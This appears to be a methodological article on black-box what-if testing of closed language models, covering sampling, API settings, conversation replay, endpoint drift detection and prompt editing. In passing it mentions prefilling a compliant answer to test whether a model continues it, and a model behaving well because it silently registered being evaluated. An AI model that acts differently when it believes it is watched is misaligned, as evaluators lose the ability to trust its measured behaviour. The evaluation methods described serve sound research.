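# Interactive what-if testing of closed large language models

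## What a what-if test is and what it can show

A what-if test is an experiment in which an analyst sends a language model a prompt, changes one aspect of the prompt, sends the new version, and compares the two sets of replies. The test does not require access to the model's internal workings, so it suits the many commercial models that outsiders can reach only by sending text and reading the replies.

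A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes while processing a particular prompt, and gradients measure how a small change in a weight or an input would alter the output. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that commercial providers run the most powerful models on their own machines and let the public only query them. The public therefore has inference-only access, which means people can send inputs and receive outputs but cannot see weights, gradients or activations. The target model is the model under study, and a query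 is one request to it that returns one sampled reply.

### Degrees of access

Much of the literature calls this "black-box access". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes it as typical of current third-party evaluations. According to *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026), providers usually let users submit a prompt and read the returned text, but withhold token probabilities, the raw scores (logits) behind them, hidden states and gradients.

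With full, or white-box, access, the analyst can read and alter activations, compute gradients and retrain the model. Anyone with enough computing power can do most of this with an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download. Partial, or grey-box, access lies in between. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes two features that matter for what-if testing as grey-box. The provider may return the log-probabilities of output tokens, which let an evaluator compute how likely an answer is instead of estimating it from repeated samples. Or the provider may allow fine-tuning, meaning further training on the customer's own data, which can bring out behaviour that ordinary prompting misses.

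The colour terms are not standard. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having a deployed system's logs, system prompts and tool-call records but not the model's weights. A company that builds on someone else's model has this kind of access. The definition does not include token probabilities.

*Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) illustrates the practical difference. It measured how much stray text affects a model's decisions. For three of its four sets of tasks, it used only open-weight models and read the probabilities of the answer labels A and B directly. It also ran the fourth set on three closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.7, where it drew ten replies to each prompt and counted the choices.

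### One test in five steps

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a 50-line animation script. The script contains a function, randomNum(max, min), which draws a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, multiplies it by max, rounds down and adds min. Calling randomNum(10, 2) therefore adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, giving a result from 2 to 11. Gemma incorrectly gave the range as 2 to 9.

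The analyst begins by picking a behaviour, something in the replies specific enough to recognise again. Here it is the misstated range.

The evaluator is the rule, classifier or judge model that turns a reply into an outcome. Karvonen and colleagues wrote a yes/no question that a judge could answer from a single reply, and had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer it. The answer is yes if the reply puts the top of the range at or near max, and no if it gives the correct range or no range. They froze the wording before any editing began. An analyst who changes the question along the way can no longer compare batches of replies, and may drift towards the result they hope for.

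The third step is to write a counterfactual prompt, which changes one chosen aspect of the original prompt and keeps everything else the same. In this case, the parameters max and min became a and b, while the arithmetic and the rest of the script stayed as they were.

Then the analyst samples replies to both versions under identical settings. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 replies to each at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is.

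Last, the analyst compares behaviour rates. The behaviour rate is the share of sampled replies to a prompt in which the evaluator finds the behaviour. For a prompt $x$ with replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$, and an evaluator $E$ that returns 1 when it finds the behaviour and 0 when it does not,

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(y_i), \qquad \Delta = \hat r(x') - \hat r(x),$$

where $x'$ is the counterfactual prompt and $\Delta$ the estimated effect of the edit. With the original names, 26 of 30 replies misstated the range, a rate of 87%. With a and b, 1 of 30 did, or 3%. The effect is a fall of 83 percentage points, far more than luck produces in samples of this size, though for narrower gaps an analyst would want confidence intervals.

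A single comparison rarely shows which aspect of the edit changed the reply. Any unfamiliar pair of names might have had the same effect. The five steps therefore form a loop, in which each result guides the next edit. CHIVE, the automated pipeline behind this example, tried other pairs. The names "upper" and "lower", which also suggest a range, triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This rules out renaming alone as the cause and points to names that sound like the two ends of a range.

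The evaluator's wording also limits what the figure of 1 in 30 can show. A reply that never mentions the range counts as a no, so the figure shows that the error nearly disappeared, but not that the other 29 replies got the range right.

Gemma's weights are open, so an analyst could have looked inside the model, but this test used only its inputs and outputs and would run the same way on a closed model. Zheng and colleagues ran a comparable test on closed models, using 24 everyday organisational decisions, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. They added a passage describing defects, delays or shortages before the task. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option about 50% of the time without the passage and under 1% of the time with it. A passage about reliable performance raised the rate by 17 points compared with no passage. For Claude Opus 4.7, the first passage lowered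 the rate by 40 points and the second raised it by 42. The evaluator was trivial because it only had to record which option the model chose.

### Four questions about one reply

Both examples start from an edit that somebody already had in mind. Analysts come to a puzzling reply with other questions too, and Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis*, sort them into four kinds. They took the list from the XAI Question Bank ("XAI" stands for explainable AI), a catalogue that Liao and colleagues compiled from studies of what users ask about models. Four of its ten categories concern a single prediction:

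- Why, or why not: which parts of the prompt led the model to this answer, or kept it from another?
- What if: what would the model answer if the text changed to something specific?
- How to be that: what small change to the text would produce a different answer?
- How to still be this: how far can the text change while the answer stays the same?

One what-if test answers one "what if" question. For example, changing the parameters to upper and lower does not remove the error. The other three questions need several tests. To explain why Gemma misread the function, an analyst has to edit several parts of the script and find which edits matter. To get a different answer, the analyst looks for the smallest edit that works, and renaming two parameters is a strong candidate.

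The question of how to keep an answer is harder, because no one can try every change that leaves the answer the same. Cheng and colleagues used a medical exam question for which GPT-3.5 correctly recommended the antibiotic nitrofurantoin for a pregnant woman with a urinary infection. They generated many shortened versions of her case description. Versions that kept both "at 22 weeks gestation" and "burning upon urination" mostly led to the same recommendation, which suggests that the two phrases are nearly sufficient. But in 20 versions that also contained both, the model named the drug less than half the time. Tests like this can show little more than that certain phrases were nearly sufficient in the versions tried.

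### From classifiers to language models

*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool built at Google Research that applies the idea to classifiers and to models that predict a number. Its running example is a model that predicts from US census data whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. The user opens one person's record in a visual interface, changes a value such as capital gain, and runs the model again. Wexler and colleagues chose to treat the model as a black box because users cannot always get at a model's internals, and a tool that does not need them works with any model.

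The practice is broader than that one tool. In *PRAXA*, Gathani, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 141 publications on visual analytics and human-computer interaction from 2014 to 2024, and found much the same procedure under names such as scenario modelling, sensitivity analysis, inverse modelling and counterfactual analysis. The data were mostly tables with several variables (68%), and only 9% were text. Each workflow centred on a single output variable. What-if analysis has thus developed largely around inputs in named columns and outputs with a single value.

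Unlike tabular data, a prompt isn't divided into columns, so the analyst has to decide what counts as a part of it. Deleting a word can leave a sentence that no user would write. There can also be many ways to word the same change. *Compared to What?* (2026) gives the example of a patient's gender, which an editor might change through an explicit statement or through the pronouns. If the model responds differently to the two versions, "the effect of gender" has no single value until the analyst specifies the edit.

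The reply is free text as well. A correct explanation of randomNum can take countless forms, so the test needs a way to decide which replies count as correct, whereas a census classifier returns a score that needs no interpretation. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) review the available methods in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* and conclude that string matching, trained classifiers and judge models are all brittle and noisy. Cheng and colleagues find that evaluators are fairly easy to define for multiple-choice questions but much harder to define for creative writing or complex reasoning.

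The reply also varies from run to run. A model that scores census records normally gives the same record the same score every time, so one run before the edit and one after are enough. A language model that samples its tokens may misstate the range in one reply and get it right in the next. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran each prompt 5 times, Zheng and colleagues 10 times, and Karvonen and colleagues 30 times, which raises the cost of a test in proportion.

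### What kind of claim a test supports

A well-run what-if test supports a causal claim for the same reason a controlled experiment does. The analyst chooses the edit, keeps everything else fixed and samples both versions the same way, so a difference in behaviour rates beyond sampling noise is an effect of the edit. The claim applies only to the prompts tested and the evaluator used. For example, a test can support the claim that parameter names suggesting a range make Gemma misstate the output of a particular function, but not the broader claim that Gemma reads parameter names instead of tracing code, which would include scripts that nobody edited.

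A what-if test also doesn't describe what happens inside the network. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour that experiments on prompts can check, and they exclude the internal computation and the training data that produced the behaviour. Michaelov and colleagues describe similar limits for closed models in general. A closed model can supply an existence proof, since one prompt on which renaming two parameters flips the answer shows that this can happen. They hold that broader explanations of behaviour are possible only in principle, and that closed models can't support claims about mechanism.

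Access to a model's internals does not automatically close the gap. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor model the transcript of a conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the target model's behaviour. Some predictors could also use one of three tools that read the target model's activations, but they did no better than a predictor with only the transcript. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom the link between them, which a what-if test measures directly. However, all the behaviours in that comparison had causes that a clean prompt edit could isolate. Such an edit may not exist for testing whether a model behaved well because it had registered, without writing so, that it was being evaluated.

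Causal theory also uses the word "counterfactual" more strictly than the term "counterfactual prompt" does. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) distinguishes counterfactuals from interventions. An intervention changes the prompt and observes what the model produces. A counterfactual is what a reply already observed would have been under the changed prompt if every random draw in the sampling had come out the same. The paper's method infers those draws after the fact, which requires the model's scores for each token. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) objects that this turns a model with real randomness into a deterministic one. He proposes treating the model as nondeterministic, which makes counterfactuals available for any black-box model. The what-if test described here is an intervention. It can show that renaming the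 parameters cuts the error rate from 87% to 3%, but not what any particular one of the 26 wrong replies would have become.

The number of possible prompts also limits what these tests can show. Charnock and colleagues point out that sampling cannot cover them efficiently, so the findings depend on which prompts an evaluator thinks to try. If an edit changes nothing, that is evidence about that edit in that prompt, but only weak evidence that the feature never matters. However, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) cites as advantages of black-box audits that they are easy to repeat and that their results reflect how the system behaves in practice.

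In a closed product, "the system" includes more than the language model. Michaelov and colleagues list hidden system prompts, filters, web search and undisclosed sampling methods among the components that may sit between a user's text and the reply. When an edit changes the product's replies, the analyst can attribute the change to the edit but cannot tell whether the language model or another component responded to it.

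## What a closed model's API lets the analyst set and see

An analyst usually reaches a closed model through its API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A chat product hides its system prompt, tools and settings, but the API lets the analyst supply most of these and vary each one in a what-if test. When a provider withdraws a setting, analysts can no longer run the tests that relied on it.

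### What goes into a request

The system prompt is a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and usually takes priority over what the user writes. An analyst can delete or reword one of its lines to test whether a behaviour depends on the developer's instructions. The position of an instruction may also matter. According to Anthropic, Claude's developer, Claude Opus 5 accepts system messages partway through a conversation, while Opus 4.7 rejects them. If a model accepts them, the analyst can test whether an instruction has the same effect on the tenth turn as on the first.

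The program normally resends the whole message history with each request, so the analyst can rewrite any earlier turn, including the model's own replies, and sample the next reply. The analyst can also add worked examples, either to the history as invented exchanges or to the prompt as plain text, and then swap, relabel or reorder them to test which aspects of them affect the reply.

A tool definition gives the name, purpose and arguments of a function the model can call, such as a web search. The analyst's program runs the function and sends back the result, so the analyst can remove a tool, reword its description or return an invented result, and see what the model does next. With some models, the analyst can also force a tool call. If the tool's only argument must be "approve" or "reject", the call gives the model's decision as one of those two labels, and the test needs no judge model.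 Claude Opus 5.5 rejects forced calls. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* suggests structured outputs instead, which hold the reply to a format the developer specifies.

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer. Anthropic's effort setting controls how deeply the model thinks and has five levels, from low to max. An analyst can run the same pair of prompts at several levels to test whether an effect persists with more reasoning. The default is high on Opus 5 and medium on Opus 5.5, so an analyst who compares the two models without setting the level changes both the model and the effort. Setting both to the same level only partly solves the problem, because Opus 5.5 still tends to think more per turn than Opus 5.

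Comparing a model with and without reasoning is harder still. The analyst can turn thinking off in Opus 5 at high effort or below, but cannot turn it off in Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* describes a partial option for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which can skip the reasoning before its reply but still writes short updates between tool calls.

A temperature near zero makes the model pick its most likely token almost every time, which reduces variation between replies. A higher temperature makes rarer replies more frequent. Two related settings restrict which tokens the model can sample. Top-p limits sampling to the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and top-k limits it to the k most likely tokens. An analyst can vary these settings to check whether an effect depends on how the provider samples.

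Anthropic's newer models Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 no longer let analysts test the effect of temperature, top-p or top-k, because they return an error if a request sets any of these to anything but the default. The same request can appear to work through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' models, because it silently ignores the three settings on Opus 4.7. An analyst who tried five temperatures there would get five batches of output at the default temperature and might conclude that temperature makes no difference.

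To prefill a reply, the analyst writes its first words and the model continues from there. If the reply starts with "The better option is", the choice should appear in the next few tokens. The analyst can also write the start of a compliant answer to test whether the model will continue it. Anthropic rejects prefilled replies on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later models. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user posted an error log from June 2026 in which a prefill was rejected on Opus 4.6 too.

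Both models came before Opus 4.7, which suggests that Anthropic dropped support for prefilling before it dropped the sampling settings. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* supports that order for the Sonnet models. It tells developers moving from Sonnet 4.5 or earlier to replace prefills, and those moving from Sonnet 4.6 or earlier to remove the sampling settings.

The table gives the rules for three Claude models, taken from Anthropic's documentation as of 9 November 2026. The launch dates come from Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). Anthropic lists the baseline settings for Claude Fable 5.2, the newest of the three.

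| Control | Claude Opus 5 (24 July 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, top-p, top-k | Non-default values rejected | No change from Opus 5 announced | Request must omit them |
| Prefilled reply | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Turning reasoning off | Allowed at high effort or below | Rejected | Rejected |
| Default effort | High | Medium | High |
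| Forced tool call | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected since Fable 5.1 |
| Edit before a stored reasoning block | No check | Checked; error or dropped reasoning | Checked for every account; error by default |

### What comes back

Each reply comes with a stop reason, which the analyst should check before the evaluator scores the text. When a safety classifier declines a request to Opus 5.5, the API still reports success, but it gives "refusal" as the stop reason and names the policy area. An evaluator looking for a particular behaviour would mark it absent from that reply, so an edit that triggered the classifier would seem to suppress the behaviour. Developers can also have another model answer declined requests automatically, so a batch collected that way may contain replies from two models.

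Claude Opus 5 hides its reasoning by default and returns a readable summary on request. Summaries are a good source of hypotheses. If one mentions a phrase from the prompt, the analyst can remove the phrase and see whether the behaviour changes. The summary alone cannot establish what caused the behaviour, because a model may not write down everything that influenced it. The analyst also cannot reliably get the full reasoning by asking for it in the reply, since Opus 5.5 may decline such requests.

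Anthropic bills reasoning tokens as output even when it withholds their text, so the output token count roughly indicates how much the model reasoned. An edit might double this count without changing the answer, and an evaluator that reads only the text would miss the difference.

Token probabilities would be the most informative output for the analyst, but only a fraction of public endpoints return them, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). An endpoint is a particular model as served by a particular provider. Providers have restricted token probabilities largely because they make it easier to copy a model or work out parts of its design.

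Suppose a model must answer A or B, and an edit raises the probability of A from 0.30 to 0.36. With token probabilities, one query to each version would reveal the change. With text alone, the analyst has to count As and Bs. The standard error of an estimate from $n$ replies, which measures its typical distance from the true value, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 100 replies to each version, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of 6.6 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,100 replies to each version. Rare answers are harder to study. If the model gives an answer once in 1,000 replies, the analyst needs about 3,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

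The difference is this large only when the answer is a single token at the start of the reply. If the model reasons first, the probability of A depends on the reasoning in that particular reply, so the analyst would have to average over many replies even if the API returned probabilities.

### Replaying an edited conversation

In a multi-turn conversation, Claude's API returns each stretch of reasoning as a "thinking block" with a signature. The program sends the block back with the next request so the model can build on its earlier reasoning. Since Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, the API has used the signature to check that the system prompt, the tools and every earlier message are unchanged. Anthropic says the check prevents people from taking reasoning produced under one set of instructions and replaying it under another, possibly adversarial, set.

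Suppose an agent deleted a file on its sixth turn, and the analyst suspects that a sentence in the user's first message caused it. The obvious test is to remove the sentence, keep the rest of the recorded conversation and sample the sixth turn again. But the edit invalidates every reasoning block that follows it, so the API either rejects the request or drops those blocks and answers without them. Rejection is the default on Fable 5.1 for accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and on Fable 5.2 for all accounts, but developers can choose to have the blocks dropped instead.

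Dropping the thinking blocks from only the edited conversation lets the test run, but then either the edit or the missing reasoning could explain a change in behaviour. To fix this, the analyst can follow the documentation's suggestion and strip every thinking block from both versions, leaving the text and tool calls in place. The versions then differ only in the edit. The result describes how the model continues a transcript without its earlier reasoning, which is not quite the situation in which the agent deleted the file.

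Alternatively, the analyst can cut the conversation at the edit and have the model regenerate all the later turns. This captures the sentence's whole effect, including on the reasoning, but the runs diverge as they go on, so the analyst needs more of them.

Most of Anthropic's other workarounds have the developer add to the conversation instead of editing it. The developer can put a new instruction in a system message at the point where it takes effect, or add a reminder that expires after one turn. They can also declare all the tools at the start, then offer or withdraw individual ones. These methods all keep the stored reasoning valid. They let an analyst test the effect of adding an instruction, but not what would have happened without an earlier sentence. Removing a turn from the middle of the conversation invalidates all later reasoning, and Anthropic offers no way for the developer's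 own program to avoid that.

Some tests avoid this problem. A single prompt has no stored reasoning before it, so the analyst can edit it freely. Changing a setting outside the system prompt, tools and messages does not count as an edit, so the analyst can also replay a recorded conversation at another effort level and keep its stored reasoning.

Reasoning blocks from Sonnet 5.5 work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, which makes it harder to share transcripts. If another research team replays the conversation from an unlinked account, the API drops the blocks without returning an error, and the team runs a different experiment. The same happens when a conversation moves from Opus 5.5 to most other models. An optional field in the response lists the dropped blocks and is worth turning on for any replay.

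### A target that moves

A what-if test requires the same model to answer both prompts, but a model's name does not guarantee this. Some names are aliases, which a provider can point to a newer version at any time. A name without a date isn't necessarily an alias, though; Anthropic describes "claude-opus-5" as a fixed identifier.

A model's output can change even when its identifier stays the same. According to Anthropic's release notes, text from three existing models, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos 5, carries a watermark from 3 November 2026, a hidden pattern that software can later recognise. Watermarking can change how often a model chooses particular words, so an analyst who compares replies from October with replies from late November may be measuring the watermark's effect as well as the edit's. Faults can also change the output. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at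 Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

Intermediaries can also change how a request is handled. Until 22 June 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning-effort setting on Claude 4.6 and newer models, and since then it has passed the setting on to Anthropic. The same request could therefore produce different behaviour in May and July 2026. In January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. It recorded the switch in its public changelog, but users who did not read it would have known only the old model's name.

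### Detecting a change from the replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) uses a two-sample test to check whether replies from a suspect endpoint could have come from the same source as a reference set. The reference replies can come from the published weights if the model is open-weight, but for a closed model the analyst has to use replies saved earlier from the same endpoint.

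The test compares replies to the same prompt in pairs. The similarity of two replies is the number of positions at which they have the same token. If $\bar k_{PP}$ is the average similarity within the reference set, $\bar k_{QQ}$ the average within the new set and $\bar k_{PQ}$ the average across the two, the distance between the sets is

$$D = \bar k_{PP} + \bar k_{QQ} - 2\,\bar k_{PQ}.$$

When nothing has changed, replies resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and $D$ is close to zero. The analyst pools the replies, randomly splits them into two new sets many times, and recalculates $D$ each time to see how large it can get by chance. If the original value exceeds nearly all the values from the random splits, the analyst concludes that the endpoint has changed.

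Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia, with an average of 10 replies to each, or 250 queries per set. In simulations with a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The differences included watermarks and quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision to save money). When they tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave replies that did not match the published weights.

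*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) is more sceptical. In its experiments with smaller models, the test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time, and usually close to 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different serving software, and concluded that the test cannot be fully trusted. The second objection matters less here than in a fraud audit, because an analyst comparing prompts needs to know that the replies have shifted even if the weights are the same.

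Chauvin and colleagues need far fewer queries because they look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At a temperature of zero, the model sometimes returns one and sometimes the other, and a tiny change in the model is enough to break the tie. Finding such prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial endpoints they tried. After they collected 50 reference replies per prompt, each check took 15 queries, three for each of five prompts. They monitored 53 endpoints over 23 days and found lasting changes on 8.

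However, the method requires the lowest temperature and a visible first token. It therefore can't be used on Claude models that reject temperature settings, and it may not work on models that hide their reasoning. The endpoints tested were also inexpensive, so the rate of 8 in 53 is weak evidence of how often flagship models change.

Monitoring is even cheaper when an endpoint returns token probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. When the researchers asked some providers to confirm the changes, Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

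*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the most practical method for current closed models. It was designed to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, and it needs only text. Five short prompts ask the model to pick from a list, such as a number, letter or colour. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so these frequencies act as a fingerprint. A chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain, compares the fingerprints on each prompt, and a formula combines the five results.

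The reference takes 5,000 requests. Each later check takes 250 and costs less than five cents for the four models priced. With 250 requests, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for all four, which included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. With 50 requests, it was still right about 98% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 92% for GLM-5.3. These figures are for swaps of one model for another. A minor update to the same model would probably be harder to detect.

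Some services send only a share of requests to a different model. Miao and colleagues simulated this too, and estimated the share from the mixture of choices. When the true share was half, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 requests and below 2 points with 2,500.

The test can also fail when the model stays the same but its settings change. Instructions to answer directly or in JSON, a structured data format, made DeepSeek Flash fail almost every check. GPT-6 Sol failed every check under larger changes, such as an added persona. The analyst can therefore infer from a failed check that something in the service has changed, but not what. For the same reason, the reference and the later checks must use identical settings.

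An analyst who runs an ordinary statistical test on an endpoint every day will eventually get a false alarm. To address this, *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) uses a fixed set of prompts and measures evidence with e-values, which the analyst can accumulate across checks and act on at any point.

### What to log

Most of these problems leave traces in the request or the response, so a test is easier to repeat if the analyst saves both in full. The record should include:

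- the exact system prompt, messages and tool definitions, along with copies of any images or documents that the request links to
- the model name in the request, the one in the response, and the company that served it
- every setting, including those left at their defaults, and the versions of the API and client library
- the time of each query and the account that sent it
- the complete reply, with its stop reason, token counts and any notice of dropped reasoning
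- the evaluator's wording and, if it is a language model, its name and settings

Library versions are worth recording because an upgrade can change requests even when the analyst hasn't edited them. On 21 October 2026, for example, Anthropic released new client libraries that use a new version of its API by default. Complete replies are also worth saving because a judge model can change or disappear as easily as the target model, and a new evaluator can still score the saved text.

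Even with complete logs, an analyst cannot run new tests on a model that the provider has withdrawn. Requests to Claude Opus 4.1 have returned an error since 5 August 2026, although researchers can apply to Anthropic for continued access.

While a model is available, the easiest way to guard against drift is to alternate queries to the original and edited prompts over a short period. A change in the service then affects both batches about equally. An analyst who returns to a test months later should sample the original prompt again instead of comparing new replies with an old baseline.

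## How to edit a prompt so that the comparison is fair

In a what-if test, the analyst attributes a change in the model's behaviour to the edit, so they need to know exactly what the edit changed. Replacing a single word can alter several things at once, and the analyst may have to rewrite many words to change only one of them.

### Kinds of edit

An analyst can remove, replace, add, reorder or paraphrase part of a prompt. The table shows each edit applied to the prompt "I'm a nurse. I've had a headache for three days. Should I see a doctor?"

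| Edit | Example | What it can test | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Delete "I'm a nurse" | Whether stating the job matters | The length of the prompt |
| Replace | "nurse" becomes "plumber" | Whether this job matters more than that one | The user's likely gender and income |
| Add | "I can't afford a doctor" | Whether cost matters | The emotional tone |
| Reorder | Put the question first | Whether position matters | Which sentence comes last |
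| Paraphrase | "My head has been aching for three days" | Whether wording matters when the meaning stays the same | The level of formality |

A fair edit changes one thing, leaves text a user might write, and matches the hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis is that the model gives nurses more technical answers than it gives people in other jobs. Removing "I'm a nurse" changes one thing and reads naturally, but it compares a nurse with someone whose job is unknown. Replacing "nurse" with "plumber" fits the hypothesis better.

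Paraphrases are also useful as a control. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research by the UK AI Security Institute on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In that research, the phrasing of the user's message substantially changed the measured behaviour. If a paraphrase shifts the behaviour rate by 10 points, a 10-point shift after changing the job in the prompt is weak evidence that the job matters.

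In *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) review 66 studies of a related task, which is to find the smallest edit that makes a classifier change its answer. As in a what-if test, the edited text should be fluent and close to the original. But that task also requires the answer to change. A what-if test must not require this, because an analyst who throws out edits that made no difference will overestimate how strongly the model responds to that kind of edit.

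### Edits that change several things at once

Suppose an analyst suspects that a model rates job applications from women lower than those from men. The prompt contains an application from Jamal Washington, and the analyst changes the name to Dorothy Schmidt. To many American readers, the new name suggests a woman, but also someone older and of a different ethnicity. If the rating falls, any of these three differences could be the reason. The edit is confounded, meaning that it changes other things besides the one the analyst wanted to test.

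To test the effect of gender, the analyst can compare Daniel Schmidt with Danielle Schmidt. The two share a surname and suggest similar ages, so the main difference is gender. Any one pair of names may have associations of its own, so the analyst should repeat the test with several pairs. The analyst can also write "D. Schmidt" in both versions and vary only the pronouns. To study ethnicity and age as well, the analyst can combine two genders, two ethnicities and two age groups into eight versions, then compare versions that differ in only one attribute.

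Age is harder to isolate. Changing only the age to 58 on an application that lists three years' work experience makes the applicant unusual, but lengthening the work history to match makes the applicant better qualified.

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) deliberately include such knock-on changes. They generate CV-style statements from an explicit causal model, a set of rules for which attributes influence which. In this model, gender affects an applicant's quality only through attributes such as education and work experience. To edit gender, they recalculate everything that depends on it, and GPT-4o writes a new statement from the same template and background details. This measures the total effect of gender, whereas swapping only the pronouns measures the direct effect, which is the one to use when testing whether a model treats equally qualified men and women differently.

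### Removing words without breaking the sentence

Deleting words at random mostly produces broken sentences. Cheng and colleagues developed an algorithm that divides a sentence into segments it can remove as units. Their example is "The patient reports trouble sleeping and intense pain in the neck."

1. **Parse.** A dependency parser, a program that analyses grammar, links each word to a parent word. Here it links "neck" to "in" as its object, and "intense" to "pain" as its modifier.
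2. **Mark.** The type of link determines whether a word is removable. An adjective usually is, but the subject of a verb is not. Items joined by "and" are a special case, because either can go if the other stays. The algorithm gives them a shared placeholder parent, written "[and]".
3. **Merge.** The algorithm joins each unremovable word to its parent, so "in", "the" and "neck" become one segment. Placeholders stay separate.
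4. **Combine.** The algorithm lists the combinations of segments that satisfy three rules, and turns each one back into a sentence.

The example has seven segments: "The patient reports", "[and]", "trouble", "sleeping", "pain", "intense" and "in the neck". The rules work as follows:

- Removing a segment removes everything that depends on it. If "pain" goes, "intense" and "in the neck" go too.
- Keeping a segment keeps its unremovable children. "The patient reports" needs an object, so "[and]" has to stay.
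- Keeping a placeholder keeps at least one of its children. The patient must therefore report trouble, pain or both.

The rules reduce the possible combinations of the seven segments from $2^7 = 128$ to 14, including the original sentence. The first complaint can take three forms (absent, "trouble" or "trouble sleeping"), and the second can take five (absent, "pain", "intense pain", "pain in the neck" or "intense pain in the neck"). Excluding the case where both are absent leaves $3 \times 5 - 1 = 14$ sentences.

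The analyst can also merge segments by hand. Treating "intense pain in the neck" as a single unit reduces the 14 sentences to 5, which saves queries when the details of the pain don't matter. The analyst can replace segments as well, for example changing "in the neck" to "in the stomach".

Cheng and colleagues tested the algorithm on 5,000 sentences, 1,000 each from medicine, law, finance, education and news. It produced an average of 34 variants per news sentence and 59 per legal sentence, with the other fields in between. A grammar checker found no new errors in 97.2% of the variants on average. The rate was lowest for finance (95.9%) and highest for medicine (98.3%), but the researchers had refined their rules on samples from the dataset that supplied the medical sentences.

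The checker's standard is fairly low, and the published samples include ungrammatical variants such as "You're losing money in than one way" and "Requires States to allocate funds according". Even a grammatical variant can mean something quite different from the original. One legal sentence requires plaintiffs who obtain certain court orders to post bond, and the algorithm shortens it to "Requires plaintiffs to post bond", which applies to every plaintiff. The analyst still needs to read the variants, especially those that drop a condition or qualification.

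### Edits written by language models

Removing text can't turn a polite request into a rude one. Researchers first relied on people to make changes like this, which was slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 project in which writing and checking one edited text took four to five minutes and cost about $0.80.

Two systems from 2021, MiCE and Polyjuice, automated this editing with small language models. MiCE used the target model's gradients to choose which words to replace, so it cannot work directly on a closed model. A second model filled the gaps with words that pointed to a different answer. Polyjuice needed no access to the target model. It was a version of GPT-2 trained to make a requested type of edit, such as a negation or deletion.

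Cheng and colleagues found that Polyjuice's deletion mode kept producing the same few variants. It took over an hour per sentence to produce as many variants as their own algorithm produced in 0.7 seconds, and the variants became less grammatical as the number grew.

An analyst can now tell a general-purpose model what to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) used instructions to, for example, make a text's sentiment negative and change nothing else. They had GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice each for about $60, or a tenth of a cent per rewrite. Models can also suggest replacements for a single segment. Cheng and colleagues' tool prompts a model for one set that preserves the meaning and another that changes it, which gives the analyst both a control and a test.

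The instruction needs to be specific. Reber and colleagues point out that "more helpful" could mean several things, and that asking for additional relevant information is clearer. They recommend reading a sample of the rewrites, revising the instruction and trying again.

### Rewriting twice

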